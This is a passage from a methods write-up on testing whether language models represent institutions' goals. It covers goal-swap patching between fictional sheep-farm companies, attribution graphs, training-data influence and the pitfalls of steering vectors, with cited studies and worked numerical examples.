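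2. They copy this part from Ostrell's story into Corvane's, at the company's name and at every later token, in several neighbouring layers. A change in one place may not be enough, because the model could read the charter again when it has to predict an action.
3. They have the model predict what Corvane will do in situations from several domains.
4. They also have it predict what Corvane's leader and members will do with their own money.
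5. They repeat the swap with a third company that has the same charter as Corvane, and with random directions of the same size. Neither should have much effect.

| Situation | As many sheep as possible | Two years' costs in the bank |
|---|---|---|
| The next field is dry and for sale | Buy it | Keep the money |
| The next field is under water | Rent pasture elsewhere | Keep the money |
| Lambs fetch a high price | Keep the ewe lambs for breeding | Sell all the lambs |
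| Nobody is buying lambs, but a neighbour needs a barn | Keep the barn for the flock | Let the barn |
| A shepherd resigns | Hire another | Leave the post empty |

The second row tests means switching for the sheep charter, and the fourth tests it for the savings charter.

For each situation, the researchers can measure how far the swap moved the prediction:

swap score = (p_swapped − p_Corvane) / (p_Ostrell − p_Corvane)

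Here p is the probability of one action. Suppose the model gives "buy the field" a probability of 0.80 for Corvane, 0.20 for Ostrell and 0.35 for Corvane after the swap. The score is (0.35 − 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.80) = 0.75, so the swap has moved the prediction for Corvane three-quarters of the way to the one for Ostrell. A score near 0.75 in every row would be much better evidence of a goal than a score of 1 for buying fields and 0 for everything else.

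The researchers should also swap information between stories that differ only in the members or only in the leader. Otherwise they couldn't distinguish a model that relies on the people in the stories from one that doesn't respond to swaps at all.

| Account | Swap between different charters | Swap between different members | Swap between different leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Corvane's predicted actions change in every domain and suit the circumstances; members' own choices stay put | Corvane's actions stay | Corvane's actions stay |
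| Population | Little change, unless members' predicted choices change too | Corvane's actions change with the members' | Little change |
| Leader | Little change, unless the leader's predicted choices change too | Little change | Corvane's actions change with the leader's |
| Wording | Changes only where the charter has its own stock phrases; means switching fails | Changes only with stock phrases | Changes only with stock phrases |

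The swap should change some predictions about the members under the agent account too. A shepherd whose employer starts saving money will probably spend less at work. The questions about individuals should therefore concern their own savings, their opinions and how they would vote in a secret ballot. If the model then predicts that every shepherd will also save more at home, the swap has probably altered a representation of the people, or of thrift in general.

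### What crisis games can add

Crisis simulations, unlike invented farms, have human data to compare with. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, used four simulations that instructors had run with graduate students in the United States. Groups of students played states, and in a wildfire scenario they played Amazon, the American Red Cross, the disaster agency FEMA and other organisations. For each actor, a group chose one economic, one security and one political action from lists of three to six options. They chose again in a second round in all but the wildfire scenario. Six language models received the same briefings and lists.

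In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25% (Grok) and 54% (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, agreement was between 16% and 33%, about what random guessing would achieve with three to six options. Agreement was highest in the wildfire scenario.

The lists would suit a goal swap because they already cover three domains. Researchers could replace the model's representation of Amazon's goal with that of the Red Cross's goal and see whether the choices it predicts for Amazon move towards relief work. They would have to offer both organisations the same options, and they could check whether the model's predictions were sensible before the swap by comparing them with the students' choices.

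As with the spinach recall, the choices alone can't distinguish the four accounts. The prompt also told the models to act as an analyst who decides for all the actors. All six models justified their choices mostly by citing stability and cooperation, which may reflect their own training more than the actors. The students were only guessing what a government or company would do.

Fitting a goal to a model's choices doesn't show that the model represents that goal. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland and three other actors in 3,604 games about control of Greenland. They used the actions to estimate how much weight each model gave to material gain, reciprocity, equality, norms and keeping commitments. These weights summarise behaviour, so a model that had only learned how newspapers write about Greenland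 could receive the same ones.

### Tracing a prediction back

In the simplest form of attribution, a researcher removes or replaces one phrase of the prompt at a time and measures how much the probability of "buy the field" falls. If it falls most without the leader's name, the prediction depends on the leader in some way. If it falls most without the charter, the model may have used the company's goal or inferred from the charter what the staff will do at work.

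Attribution graphs trace the steps between a model's input and its output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for part of a language model, using features that people can often interpret. For a given prompt, they fixed the model's attention patterns and added correction terms so that the substitute gave exactly the same output as the original model. They then drew a graph whose nodes were words in the prompt, active features, correction terms and possible outputs. The strength of a link between two features is the activity of the first multiplied by the weight of its connection to the second. If a feature for buying land received 0.9 from a feature for growth, 0.3 from one for the leader and 0.1 from the word "field", its total input would be 1.3, most of it from growth.

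In one example involving an institution, a model was given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completed the acronym with "DAG". The attribution graph contained paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from those features to the output. The model could complete the acronym this way without representing anything the group does.

These graphs are incomplete. Without the corrections, the largest substitute for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only half the time. For graphs of two prompts about state capitals, *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports average scores of 0.53 and 0.83 out of 1 on two measures of how much the features account for. The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another. This gap is serious here because attention may determine whether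 the model looks up the company's goal or the leader's. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested their graphs by altering features and checking whether the effects matched, which they mostly did. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced *circuit-tracer*, a library that makes such graphs from popular open-weight models and can also set features to chosen values. A researcher could use it to look for candidate goal features and then run the swap on them.

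Training-document attribution is an attempt to identify which texts led the model to make the prediction. Retraining the model without each document in turn would show this, but it would take far too much compute for a large model. Researchers can instead use influence functions to estimate how a little more training on one document would change the weights, and how that change would affect the probability of the prediction.

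| The prediction runs through | Important words in the prompt | Internal path | Influential training documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's name | The leader's name and career | From features for the leader to the action | Reports about this leader, including in earlier jobs |
| The members | Descriptions of the staff | From several features for people, whose effects add up | Reports about similar staff elsewhere |
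| A goal variable | The charter or past decisions | From many clues to a few shared features, which combine with the circumstances | Reports about other institutions with the same goal, even in other sectors |
| Stock phrases | The words just before the prediction | From those words almost directly to the output | Texts with nearly the same sentence |

The last column would be especially useful for real institutions. If a prediction about Toyota depends mainly on old articles about Toyota, the model has probably memorised a habit. Influence from articles about a shipyard and a bank that were also trying to expand would suggest that the model has a more general idea of what such companies do. This evidence would still need support from a swap, because the model could have learned a general rule about ambitious managers from the same articles.

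### A change of tone or of the model's own stance

A vector for "growth" might make the model more optimistic about everything, so that it predicts that Corvane will buy the field, but also that the price of wool will rise and that buying fields is wise. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, removing the 16 features that mattered most to both the probe and the model changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". The features controlled the output, but mainly by making "True" more likely regardless of the statement.

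As a control, the growth goal should call for "yes" in half the situations and "no" in the other half. Short fixed answer options reduce the influence of tone. The researchers should also have the steered model predict what a second company in the same story will do, forecast the weather and advise Corvane on what to do. If these answers change as much as the prediction about Corvane, the vector isn't specific to Corvane's goal. Billa measured side effects on 50 unrelated prompts, and the same check would work here.

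### Activations outside their normal range

Steering can also produce an activation that no text would produce. Patching can do this too if it copies only part of an activation. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods moved activations away from their natural distribution.

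*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) shows how steering in a straight line can go wrong. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a ring. When the researchers moved an activation in a straight line from one day to another, it cut across the ring, and the model's probabilities jumped between days that aren't neighbours. When they moved it along the ring, the probabilities shifted through the days in order. If companies' goals lie on a curve, a point halfway along the straight line between "expand" and "save" may not represent a moderately ambitious company.

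Copying the goal from a real story is safer than pushing hard along a vector, and researchers should check how unusual the altered activations are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports such a check for Gemma 3. The altered activations pointed in nearly the same direction as the originals (cosine similarity above 0.99) and had 91% to 110% of their length. These differences were about as large as those between ordinary prompts. Changes of similar size at other tokens didn't have the same effect on the answer, so general disruption probably didn't cause the effect.

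### A route the model doesn't normally take

An intervention can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues built a tiny network that adds up three units and outputs class A if the total is above zero. In the table, class A stands for companies that buy land. Steering adds the average difference between the two classes.

| Company | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
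| Buys land, example 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Buys land, example 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Doesn't buy, both examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't buy, example 1, after steering | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Doesn't buy, example 2, after steering | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering changes the answer for both companies that don't buy. For one of them, the change goes through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input, so that result isn't evidence of how the network normally computes its answer.

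Researchers can look for components that become active only after steering. They can also remove the goal direction while the model reads ordinary stories. If the model normally uses that direction, its predictions about Corvane should get worse. If they don't, steering may work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. This control is not decisive, because a redundant copy of the goal elsewhere in the model could also preserve the predictions. Grant and colleagues add that an intervention may look harmless in one context and change the output in another, which is a reason to test it on many different stories.

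### When steering has no effect

Steering may fail even if the model uses a goal. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes unreliable steering mainly to training pairs whose activation differences point in conflicting directions and partly cancel out when averaged. Researchers can check for this before steering by comparing the difference for each pair of stories with the average. If the difference for "expand" points one way for farms and another for banks, a single vector for both will probably be weak.

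The intervention may also be at the wrong layer. In the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found one direction informative across a wide range of early layers, but intervening along it had by far the clearest effect at layer 5. A goal-swap experiment should therefore include a swap known to work, such as replacing one country's features with another's and checking that the capital changes. If the capital changes but Corvane's plans don't, the method works in that model, and it becomes more likely that the researchers have the wrong direction for the goal or that there is no such goal to swap.
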